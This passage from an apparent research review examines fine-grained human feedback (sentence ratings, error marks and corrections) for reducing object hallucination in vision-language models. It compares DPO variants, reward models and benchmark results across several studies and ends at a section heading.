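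With 146 responses, chance considerably affects the results. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, the drop in the share with any error, from 65.1% to 55.5%, would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so it could be luck. The drop in object errors from 34.3% to 21.9% is better supported, at 2.4 standard errors. Another test from the same paper illustrates the noise. When Yu and colleagues restored the random cropping of training images, which they had removed as a source of hallucinations, the share of responses with any error rose to 59.6%, as they expected, but the share with an object error fell to 18.5%.

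### A second look at the starting point

On Object HalBench, an automatic test that checks the objects named in detailed descriptions of 300 photographs, the improvement looks much larger. The share of responses naming an absent object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) later tested the version of Muffin trained on visual questions but not on corrections, and it scored 21.5%. About three quarters of the fall therefore came before the training on corrections.

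This seems to contradict the human evaluation, where visual questions had no effect on object errors, but the two tests differ. Object HalBench uses only descriptions and counts only the common objects labelled in COCO, while two thirds of the human evaluation were questions. A model trained on answers of a few words may also write shorter descriptions, which name fewer objects of any kind.

Fu and colleagues then trained the 21.5% version on a larger release of Yu and colleagues' data, with 5,000 examples. Plain DPO brought it down to 13.1%, close to RLHF-V's 12.2%. This is useful support because Gunjal and colleagues and Yu and colleagues give only one result for each training setting. A single run can show that a method worked once on one model, but not how much the result would vary if the training examples came in a different order. That variation could matter when results differ by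 only a few responses.

The age of the models also limits the conclusions. InstructBLIP and Muffin date from 2023 and made so many errors that several different treatments improved them, including training on ordinary questions. A model that rarely hallucinates cannot lower its rate by as much. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% relative to its starting level. Fu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.6, a newer version, with plain DPO on the corrections. Its rate on Object HalBench fell from 14.1% to 11.0%, a difference of about nine responses if all 300 were counted.

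Adding further terms to the loss helped more. Fu and colleagues' full method combines plain DPO with Yu and colleagues' weighting of corrected segments, a separate term for single tokens, and a comparison between the photograph and a noisy copy. It reached 6.2% on Muffin and 4.9% on LLaVA-1.6. Without the weighted segments, the LLaVA-1.6 figure rose to 8.6%, so the weighting may help more in combination than alone. However, the researchers chose the strength of this term using results on AMBER, another benchmark they report.

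Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V still named absent objects because they suited the scene. They took the ten most common objects in four kinds of scene, including kitchens, and measured how much more often a model invented them there than in photographs generally. The increase averaged 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. But RLHF-V invented fewer objects everywhere, so its increase in percentage points could be smaller even if the scene influenced it just as much. In kitchens its rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, or by more than half, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 18.9% to 23.9%, or by about a quarter. The comparison omits the original Muffin, so the effect of the corrections is unclear.

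### What marking and correcting each teach

Marks and corrections push the same model in different directions. For the kitchen description, the effects would be roughly these:

| Text | Fine-grained DPO on marks | Dense DPO on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| "a steel kettle sits on the stove" | More likely | Almost no change |
| "A black cat sleeps" | Less likely | Less likely |
| "A potted fern stands" | No direct effect | More likely |
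| "She seems to be preparing a meal for her family" | No direct effect | Almost no change |

Yu and colleagues criticise Gunjal and colleagues' method because the marks don't contain the right answer. When training makes the cat less likely, the lost probability could go to the fern, but also to a dog or a white cat. A correction includes the fern, so training can shift probability towards it.

Marks also reward true statements, an advantage this criticism leaves out. A correction leaves the accurate mention of the kettle unchanged, whether or not the annotator was impressed that the model spotted it. However, giving every accurate segment the same reward favours statements the model already makes often and gets right, which may be one cause of the more generic descriptions.

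Training on correct answers only helps if the model can learn to produce them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the original Muffin's rate. The researchers concluded that the descriptions included more than their model could see. Corrections are less risky because they keep the model's own level of detail, but a person can still correct the time on a blurred clock that the model can't read.

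*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) raises a related objection: text that someone else has corrected is "off-policy", meaning the model in training would not have written it, and is inefficient to learn from. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) explains that DPO adjusts the frozen model's probabilities, so it can do little for an answer that the frozen model would almost never give. Suppose the frozen model gives the cat a probability of 30% and the fern 0.01%. If training raises the fern a hundredfold, to 1%, and leaves the cat where it is, the plain DPO loss with $\beta=0.5$ falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Judged by this loss, the pair is nearly solved, but the model is still thirty times as likely to write about the cat as about the fern.

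The loss can also improve when the right answer becomes less likely, for example if the cat (wrong) falls from 30% to 3% while the fern (right) falls from 1% to 0.5%. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions earlier work in which DPO lost accuracy on pairs that differed by only a few edits, as a description and its corrected version do. That work added a term to the loss to keep the preferred text likely.

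Yet there are good reasons to keep the differences within a pair small. *DCRM* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that the best pairs have many desired differences but differ little overall. Corrected responses differ little from the originals, but with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per response, they offer few desired differences. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) uses a loss in which one part counts only the tokens that describe the edited detail, as if $\gamma$ in Yu and colleagues' weighting were infinite.

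### Corrections weighted by severity

Yu and colleagues' loss gives an invented object and a wrong count the same weight per token. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each error a severity score. GPT-4V produced the corrections by checking each sentence, naming the types of error and making minimal edits. In a manual check, 93.5% of its detections and corrections were right.

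The score multiplies two numbers. The first starts at 1, increases by 0.5 for each additional type of error in the sentence, and is multiplied by 1.2 if an object is wrong. The second is 0.5 if the model in training identifies its own sentence as wrong without help, 1 if it does so only when given GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it fails even then. A sentence about a cat with an object error and an attribute error would score $1.5\times1.2\times1.5=2.7$ if the model never identified it as wrong. A sentence whose only error was the number of mugs would score 0.5 if the model identified it as wrong without help.

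A response's score $s$ is the average over its wrong sentences, weighted by their length. In the loss, $s$ multiplies the rejected text's side of the comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-s\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Multiplying only one side stops the shared words from cancelling. When $s$ is above 1, training can reduce the loss by making the true opening of the description less likely.

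The method still reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that named an absent object from 47.3% to 4.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the corrected pairs. Plain DPO on corrections for 5,000 randomly chosen images lowered the share to 6.1%, and choosing images that were more likely to cause errors lowered it to 5.6%. The severity scores brought it to 4.5%, and directing the model's attention to the relevant parts of the image brought it to 4.1%. The additions mattered more on MMHal-Bench, where plain DPO on the random images reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 58% to 51%, and the full method to 41%.

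*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) applies sentence-by-sentence correction to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Open models make the corrections, and splitting the task into single sentences makes those corrections more reliable.

### Choosing between the model's own sentences

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SENTINEL, which has the model write several versions of the next sentence and trains it to prefer a true one to a false one, without using corrections. The labels come from two object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, rather than human annotators.

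Suppose the model has written the first four sentences of the kitchen description, all of them true. It writes several candidates for the fifth, such as "A black cat sleeps on the windowsill" and "A wooden spoon lies on the counter". A program extracts the objects from each candidate, and both detectors look for them in the photograph. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. The program ignores any object on which they disagree. Here both detectors find the spoon and neither finds the cat, so the spoon sentence becomes the preferred text and the cat sentence the rejected text. The program then adds the spoon sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next sentence.

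The preferred sentence also has to mention something the description has already named, in this case the counter. Sentences without such a link worked slightly less well and required more training pairs.

The loss is plain DPO with the earlier sentences treated as part of the prompt. These sentences would cancel out of the loss anyway, so omitting them only saves computation. Their accuracy, however, affects the results. When Peng and colleagues built pairs on earlier sentences that contained hallucinations, the trained model named an absent object in 14.3% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 4.3% when the earlier sentences were accurate. The method is based on the idea that one error leads to others. Removing the invented objects from the second sentence of a description also reduced the number in later sentences.

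Because both sentences come from the model, the preferred one is something it might well have written, which answers the objection that corrections are off-policy. But if no candidate mentions the fern, the model never learns to mention it and learns to write about the spoon instead.

To test how much the model's own wording matters, Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of each pair in a different style. After training on the rewritten pairs, the model named an absent object in 4.8% of responses, compared with 4.3% for the original pairs, a difference of one or two responses out of 300. Its score on MM-Vet, a general test of answering questions about images, fell more clearly, from 32.6 to 31.3. Unfamiliar wording seems to have little effect on hallucination in this setting, though the rewrites changed only the style and did not require the model to describe details it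 could not see.

The treatment of doubtful cases had a larger effect. Ignoring the objects on which the detectors disagreed gave 4.3%, counting them as hallucinated gave 8.3%, and counting them as real gave 10.3%. When Gunjal and colleagues trained their reward model, they counted sentences with an "unsure" segment as inaccurate. SENTINEL's results suggest that leaving those sentences out might have been better.

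Because a detector supplies the labels, Peng and colleagues could collect many. With 2,000 pairs, 39.0% of LLaVA-1.5's responses still mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. This fell to 4.3% with 8,600 pairs. They compare their results with 12.2% for RLHF-V, which used 1,400 human corrections, but that is Yu and colleagues' figure for Muffin, a larger model that had already been trained on visual questions. Because the models differ, the gap between 12.2% and 39.0% is weak evidence that a human correction is more valuable than a detector label.

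Object HalBench also suits the method because it counts invented objects, the errors the detectors are meant to detect. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, the F1 score rose by 6.3 points for whether an object exists, 4.9 for numbers, 3.6 for attributes and 2.9 for relationships. The detectors checked only whether objects exist, so training on objects helped a little with other errors too.

Peng and colleagues repeated the process with newer models, using each model's own sentences. These are the shares of Object HalBench responses that named an absent object:

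| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 52.7% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 46.0% | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 15.0% | 4.7% |

All five models end up between 3% and 5%, regardless of their starting rates. The reduction of more than 90% applies only to the LLaVA-1.5 models. For Qwen2.5-VL the reduction is 69%, or about 10 percentage points, compared with 48 for LLaVA-1.5. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments on InstructBLIP and Muffin that training on single sentences still helps when a model makes fewer errors, at least for common objects that a detector can find.

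## Direct comparisons of part-by-part and overall feedback

Most of the training experiments described so far compare a model before and after training. They show that sentence ratings, marks and corrections can reduce hallucinations. A developer also needs to know whether the same effort spent on overall ratings would have worked as well. Answering that requires comparing two models that differ only in the feedback, but changing the feedback usually also changes other things, such as the annotators, the texts they judge, the loss or the hours of work.

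Only a few studies come close to directly comparing part-by-part and overall feedback, and several of them use text without images. In the text-only studies, annotators check a long answer against written sources, which resembles checking a description against a photograph.

### One label per description or one per sentence

Yan and colleagues ran the most direct test on image descriptions when they compared sentence-level verdicts with one verdict per description in ViGoR's reward model. These were the scores on MME, the benchmark of short questions about images:

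| Labels for the reward model | MME score |
|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 960.1 |
| One per description | 1,027.4 |
| One per sentence | 1,309.3 |

Sentence labels added 349 points, about five times as many as overall labels did. Both kinds of label came from the same annotation work, so the photographs, annotators and hours were the same.

However, a program, not a person, computed the overall labels from the sentence ratings. It marked a description as bad if any sentence was wrong. The kitchen description, with its one invented cat, would get the same label as a description with six false sentences, although a person comparing the two would easily pick the better one.

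The rule is especially crude for a model that makes many errors. If LLaVA's descriptions were like ShareGPT's in HalDec-Bench, only about 7% would be flawless. ViGoR chooses among five descriptions of each photograph, and in about 70% of cases ($0.93^5$) all five would contain an error, assuming errors occur independently. In those cases, a reward model that perfectly predicted the overall label would have no basis for choosing. The number of wrong sentences would have been a more useful overall label. However, the computed labels are probably more accurate than real overall verdicts, because they are based on a check of every sentence, which annotators who give only one verdict may skip.

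The last two rows of the table may also not be comparable. The score of 1,309.3 is the same as the one Yan and colleagues report for the complete ViGoR system, which includes the object detector. They describe the test as a comparison of reward models trained on human feedback, but give no separate MME score for a system without the detector. The comparison is fair if they used the detector with both reward models, but if they used it only with the sentence-level one, some of the 282-point gap comes from the detector.

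The unfair version seems more likely. GPT-4V ranked the detector-only system's descriptions well above the original LLaVA's, so a system with both the detector and overall labels should have gained more than 67 points, unless the overall labels did harm. This is only an inference from a different test. Even the reward model isn't independent of the detector, because it started from a version of LLaVA that had already been trained on the detector's feedback.

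MME requires only very short answers, so the result doesn't show whether sentence labels made the descriptions more accurate. The size of the gap is encouraging, but the experiment can't show how much of it would remain in a comparison with real overall ratings.

### Corrections in place of comparisons

Yu and colleagues also compared corrections with overall feedback collected from people. They trained on 2,200 comparisons about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF instead of their own data, and measured errors on the same 146 requests as in their main evaluation. Training on 200 corrections reduced the share of responses with an error about as much as training on all 2,200 comparisons, and the share kept falling as they added more corrections.

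If a correction really is worth eleven comparisons, it would be worth buying even at eleven times the price, or $3.30 instead of $0.30. But the two data sets differ in more than the type of feedback. The corrections were made to responses from Muffin, the model that Yu and colleagues were training, while the comparisons were between responses from a version of LLaVA. DPO can do little about text that the model in training would almost never write. The comparisons may therefore have improved Muffin less because they covered another model's mistakes, and comparisons of Muffin's own responses might have worked better.

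The prompts, the annotators and their instructions also differed. The loss probably did too, since dense DPO gives extra weight to corrected segments, which a comparison doesn't have.

The match between 200 and 2,200 is also imprecise. With only 146 responses from each model, two models that look equally good could easily differ by ten percentage points.

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues also compare the finished systems, reporting that RLHF-V, which used 1,400 corrections, outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, which used 10,000 comparisons. In the human evaluation, 55.5% of RLHF-V's responses contained an error, against 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's. This is weaker evidence than the data swap, because the systems also differ in their language models, their other training data and their training algorithms. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, two general models without special training against hallucination, also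 did better than LLaVA-RLHF without part-by-part feedback, each with an error rate of 61.0%.

### Six minutes per question

The best-matched comparison of human feedback comes from research on text models. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had the same group of 15 crowdworkers give both part-by-part and overall feedback on answers to factual questions. The workers had Wikipedia passages to check the answers against. The answers came from T5-large, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

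For part-by-part feedback, a worker read one answer and marked every passage that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or impossible to verify. The worker also listed missing information and wrote a corrected version. For overall feedback, a worker read four answers to the same question and compared all six pairs. Each task took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. Each kind of feedback therefore took about 285 hours for the roughly 2,850 training questions.

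Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models on the part-by-part labels, one each to judge the relevance of each sub-sentence, the factual accuracy of each sentence, and the completeness of the whole answer. They trained a single reward model on the comparisons. They then trained both versions of T5 with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Jing and Du later used for images.

On 200 test questions, the workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in answers from the model trained on part-by-part feedback. They also judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Training on comparisons also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevant text and repetition.

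These measures favour part-by-part feedback, because they cover the same types of error that its reward models were trained to detect. The workers' overall preference is a tougher test, because the comparison-trained model was trained on overall preferences. The workers preferred the part-by-part model in 30.5% of cases (61) and the comparison-trained model in 24.5% (49), and called 45% a tie. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

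The reward models' accuracy helps explain why comparisons were less effective for training. The model trained on comparisons predicted the workers' choice between two answers only 57.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own set of pairs. The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, although always answering "no error" would have been right for about 68% of the training sentences. Choices between long answers are evidently very noisy. Two workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error, and Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on comparisons but give no figure.

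Even in this careful design, several things changed at once. Part-by-part feedback located the errors, but it also sorted them into types and included corrections, which Wu and colleagues used to train the completeness model. The results can't show how much each of these contributed. Having three reward models also meant having three weights to adjust, and the weights made a large difference:

| Training | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
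|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 78.1% | 0.101 | Not given |
| Part-by-part, relevance weight 0.4 | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Part-by-part, relevance weight 0.3 | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Part-by-part, relevance weight 0.2 | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

The scores come from the part-by-part reward models, so models trained with those reward models have an advantage. Even so, with a relevance weight of 0.4, the part-by-part model did worse than the comparison-trained one on both measures. It had learned from the penalty for irrelevant text to give short answers and leave out material from the passages. The main results use a weight of 0.3, which the researchers chose to balance the three rewards. With overall comparisons, annotators set this balance themselves by weighing relevance against completeness each time they choose.

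### Marks that a model turns into rewrites

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), a newer text study, also recorded how long each kind of feedback took. Four annotators read pairs of answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages or research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better answer.

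All this took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, presumably because annotators spent most of the time reading. This fits the division of annotation time into observing and recording. The increase may be larger for image descriptions if annotators have to rate every sentence. Here they marked only what stood out, an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

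Llama then rewrote each answer to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each step produced a new version that differed from the last in one place. The researchers trained Llama on pairs of versions, with the later one as the preferred text, and had people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

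| Training data | Training pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Single steps, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Single steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 155-point gap between the choices and the reduced sample of single steps corresponds to a win rate of about 71%, so the advantage does not come only from having more pairs. This advantage is uncertain, though, because it is based on 263 human judgements spread over seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the choices and the full set of single steps runs from 4 to 247 points.

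The models that learned from rewrites also went through supervised fine-tuning on the fully rewritten answers. This stage alone did not help, leaving Llama at 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the preferred rewrites were second attempts, while the choices were between two first drafts. Llama might have improved its answers considerably if asked to revise them without any human marks. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown how much the human feedback contributed.

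The two kinds of feedback may also have involved unequal amounts of human work. The researchers report 277 annotated answers and 277 pairs for each of the smaller data sets. Judging 277 answers two at a time would give only about 139 choices, so if they collected 277 choices, annotators must have judged twice as many answers for the paired comparisons.

For vision-language models, the method is a compromise between marking errors and correcting them. The annotator would mark the word "cat", and the model would rewrite the sentence. The annotator then doesn't have to name the fern, but the method relies on the same model that wrongly reported a cat to correct the error. Llama was given the source document as text, which makes a correct revision easier.

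### Changing the reward but not the feedback

Other experiments keep the judgements the same and change only how training uses them. They can show whether it helps to reward each part of a text separately, but not whether annotators should label the parts.

Wu and colleagues ran a clean test of this kind on toxic language. They used an existing classifier that gives any text a toxicity score $T$ between 0 and 1. One version of GPT-2, an early language model, received a single reward of $1-T(y)$ at the end of each text $y$. The other received a reward after each sentence $y_j$, equal to the change that the sentence made:

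$$r_j=T(y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1})-T(y_1,\ldots,y_j).$$

Suppose the toxicity score is 0 before any text, 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and still 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are then −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to −0.6. The single reward for the whole text would be 0.4. The single reward is always 1 more than the sum of the sentence rewards, so the only extra information in the sentence rewards is where the toxicity came from.

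The researchers generated four texts per prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores across prompts. Over three training runs, the average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards. However, the researchers tuned the two versions separately, so the single-reward version also had a KL penalty three times as strong and discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95. Long and colleagues ran a close equivalent for images, comparing sub-sentence rewards with shared rewards, both based on the same lists of objects.

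If locating the reward helps this much, a developer might try to get sentence rewards out of ordinary comparisons. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, did so for text. Their reward model scores the answer up to the end of each sentence and takes the difference from the previous score, as in the toxicity experiment. It then combines the differences into one score for the answer:

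$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left[r(x,c_1,\ldots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\ldots,c_{i-1})\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $n$ is the number of sentences and $w_i$ is a learned weight. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary reward model for whole answers. The learned weights prevent this, so training on comparisons also affects the scores of individual sentences.

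The sentence-level reward model learned from about 64,000 comparisons of whole answers, labeled by AI models. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two answers higher, it scored 2.7% higher on average than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Qiu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model, and had another AI model compare the two models' answers to 805 prompts. The model trained with sentence rewards won 58.5% of the time.

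Most of this advantage disappears after a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, which lowers the win rate to 51.4%. With 805 prompts, chance alone could shift a result by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. In a narrower test, both models trained with the same sentence-level reward model, but one received its scores sentence by sentence and the other received only the total. The model that received sentence-by-sentence scores won 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after the correction for length.

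Comparing human sentence ratings with an ordinary reward model for whole texts doesn't separate the value of the ratings from the benefit of placing rewards more precisely. A stricter comparison would train a sentence-level reward model on overall feedback and check whether human sentence ratings still add anything. The ratings might well help more with text about images than with general text, because an annotator can identify a false sentence directly, while a reward model has to infer it from many comparisons.

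Yu and colleagues' test of dense DPO also kept the feedback the same. They trained on the same corrections with plain DPO, which gives the corrected words no extra weight. The responses with each type of error, out of 146, were:

| Type of error | Dense DPO | Plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 32 | 32 |
| Position | 11 | 17 |
| Number | 21 | 17 |
| Any | 81 | 84 |

Dense DPO did better on positions and worse on numbers, and the overall difference of three responses (55.5% against 57.5%) could easily be chance. Two of the three were answers to MMHal-Bench questions, so the difference among the 50 image descriptions was only one response. This small difference is consistent with the arithmetic of corrected pairs, because most of the unchanged words cancel even without the extra weight. The extra weight explains little of any advantage that corrections have over comparisons here.

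### When more detailed feedback did worse

Collins and colleagues found a case where overall ratings worked better than part-by-part feedback. Besides their experiment with an artificial standard of quality, they tried to predict how satisfied real people were with about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

One reward model learned to predict this score directly. The others predicted up to twelve separate attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or whether it showed the objects named in the prompt, and combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images more accurately when both kinds of model trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was larger when both had the same labeling budget, assuming every attribute cost as much to label as the overall rating.

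That assumption is too pessimistic about detailed feedback, since people in the researchers' own timings judged most single attributes faster than overall quality. But correcting it would not have reversed the result, because the attribute models did worse even with the same number of images.

The labels may be to blame, since AI models supplied all the attribute labels and these may not match what people would have said. The design of the reward models also put the attributes at a disadvantage, because it reduced each image to at most twelve numbers. If people liked an image for a reason that none of the attributes covered, the weighted sum could not reflect it. A score built only from sentence accuracy has the same limitation, since it gives a description no credit for including a detail it could have left out.

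The difference also mattered less when the two kinds of reward model were used to select images than it did in prediction. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure in the remaining cases.

This is evidence against asking more questions about a whole image, but it is less relevant to locating errors in a text. An attribute such as "captivating" applies to the whole image and may have little to do with what a person wants from it. By contrast, the statement that a black cat sleeps on the windowsill is a specific part of the output and is either true or false.

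### What each comparison held fixed

| Study | What the researchers compared | What stayed the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, images | Sentence labels and one label per description | Photographs, annotators, hours | A program computed the overall labels; perhaps the detector |
| Yu and colleagues, data swap, images | Corrections and comparisons | Starting model, test requests | Prompts, source of the responses, annotators, probably the loss |
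| Yu and colleagues, dense DPO, images | Extra weight on corrected words and none | Starting model, corrections | Nothing reported |
| Wu and colleagues, questions, text | Marked errors and comparisons | Questions, workers, minutes per question, starting model | Error types, corrections, number of reward models |
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity, text | Rewards per sentence and one per text | Classifier, starting model | Strength of the KL penalty, discounting of later rewards |
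| CH-Wang and colleagues, text | Marked passages and choices | Annotators, nearly equal time per pair | Rewriting by the model, extra fine-tuning, loss |
| Qiu and colleagues, text | Sentence-level and ordinary reward models | Comparisons, starting model | Length of the answers |
| Collins and colleagues, generated images | Attribute labels and overall ratings | Images, score to predict | AI models supplied the attribute labels |

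None of the image studies compares part-by-part feedback with overall ratings that the same people gave in the same number of hours. In such an experiment, one vision-language model would write two descriptions of each photograph in a single pool. Every annotator would spend equal time comparing descriptions, rating sentences and making corrections, in random order.

Given the same 200 hours, annotators could make 10,000 comparisons at 72 seconds each, or rate every sentence in about 1,700 descriptions at 7 minutes each. The researchers should let the faster method cover more photographs, because that is one of its advantages. They should also train a sentence-level reward model on the comparisons, as Qiu and colleagues did, so that overall feedback also benefits from rewards for individual sentences.

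Other annotators would then judge the accuracy and coverage of each description without knowing which model wrote it. They would need to check about 1,600 descriptions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in the share of descriptions with an error. That is roughly eleven times as many responses per model as Yu and colleagues evaluated. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary between runs.

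The experiment would need at least two starting models, one that makes many errors and one that makes few. Sentence ratings add less information when errors are rare, so a clear advantage on an older model might shrink or disappear on a current one.

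## Whether models become more accurate or only say less

A model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving out details it might get wrong, without getting better at reading images. If training penalises false sentences but not omissions, short or vague descriptions are the least likely to be penalised.

Here is how three simple rewards would score versions of the kitchen description:

| Description | −1 per false sentence | Share of sentences that are true | +1 per true sentence, −1 per false one |
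|---|---|---|---|
| All six sentences | −1 | 83% | 4 |
| Without the cat sentence | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| Only "A woman stands at a kitchen counter" | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Under the first two rewards, one safe sentence does as well as five true ones. The incentive is stronger than the table suggests, because the model can't know for certain which of its sentences are false. Suppose the sentence about the mugs has a 90% chance of being true. Under the first reward, writing it costs 0.1 points on average and leaving it out costs nothing. In general, if a true sentence earns $a$ and a false one loses $b$, a sentence that is true with probability $p$ is worth writing only if

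$$p>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a=0$, the model should write only what is certain. With $a=b$, it should write anything more likely to be true than false, including trivia. If $b$ is nine times $a$, it should write only what is more than 90% likely to be true.

None of these rewards discourages a model from leaving out details within a sentence. "Some mugs hang on the wall" gets the same reward as "Three white mugs hang from hooks on the wall" and is less likely to be wrong.

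### Measuring coverage

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a model that outputs nothing doesn't hallucinate but doesn't help anyone. They leave commentary out of their error rate so that a model can't lower it by adding remarks about an image's atmosphere, but a response of one safe sentence would still get a perfect score.

Detecting omissions requires a record of what is in the photograph. Long and colleagues use lists of objects and add up the counts over all test photographs:

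$$h=\frac{\sum_i|G_i\setminus T_i|}{\sum_i|G_i|},\qquad c=\frac{\sum_i|G_i\cap T_i|}{\sum_i|T_i|},\qquad \text{combined score}=\frac{2(1-h)c}{(1-h)+c}.$$

$G_i$ is the set of listed objects that description $i$ mentions, and $T_i$ is the set of listed objects that are in photograph $i$. The hallucination rate $h$ is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and $c$ is coverage.

Suppose the objects listed as present in the kitchen are the woman, counter, carrots, board, apron, kettle, stove, mugs, window and fern. The description mentions nine of these ten and the cat, which is not listed, so $h$ is 10%, $c$ is 90% and the combined score is 90%. The single sentence about the woman at the counter has an $h$ of 0% and a $c$ of 20%, so its combined score is 33%.

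The combined score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two parts. For most models the lower part is coverage, so a small gain in coverage can hide a larger rise in hallucinations. A model with 11.8% hallucinations and 50.5% coverage scores 64.2%, and it would score the same with 17% hallucinations and 52.3% coverage. Readers who care more about false statements than omissions therefore need the separate figures.

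### Signs in the human-feedback studies

Gunjal and colleagues had the impression, from reading some of the output, that descriptions were slightly more generic after fine-grained DPO, but they did not measure coverage. They suggested training additional reward models for descriptiveness and informativeness, but left this to future work.

Yu and colleagues give numbers. GPT-4 assigned all of these scores, and higher is better:

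| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description (LLaVA-Bench) | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| Complex reasoning (LLaVA-Bench) | 97.7 | 91.6 |
| Conversation (LLaVA-Bench) | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| Informativeness (MMHal-Bench) | 33.4 | 40.0 |

They conclude that the model became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. That is a fair reading of the four scores together, but the score for detailed description, the task where hallucinations are most common, went down. The corrections may not be the cause, since the earlier training on visual questions could also have shortened the descriptions. There are no scores on these measures for the model between the two stages.

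In one example from Yu and colleagues, RLHF-V describes a photograph of a dog watching television in 37 words, while InstructBLIP uses more than 140. They say that RLHF-V's shorter descriptions convey a comparable amount of useful information in such cases, since much of the longer text is false.

They also criticise limiting the length of answers to reduce hallucination, and their results for LRV, a model that does this, show that a single measure can mislead. LRV named an absent object in 32.3% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 50.5% for Muffin. But it scored only 47.3 for detailed description, and annotators looking for errors of every type found at least one in 82.9% of its responses, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

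GPT-4V ranked the version of ViGoR trained only on human feedback much better than the original LLaVA on hallucinations (2.48 against 3.28, where lower is better) but about the same on detail (2.96 against 3.01). The version trained only with the object detector ranked better than LLaVA on both, at 2.26 for hallucinations and 2.06 for detail.

One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues used positive scores to break ties between candidate descriptions. With the detector, several of the five candidates may often have had no penalty, and the one that named the most real objects was then chosen. Deleting faulty sentences would not explain the difference, because it applied to both versions.

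The human-feedback studies report one impression that the text became vaguer, one lower score and one unchanged rank. None of them measured how much of an image the descriptions covered. Yu and colleagues compared descriptions with lists of objects on Object HalBench, but only to find mentions of objects that weren't in the image.

### Lists of present and absent objects

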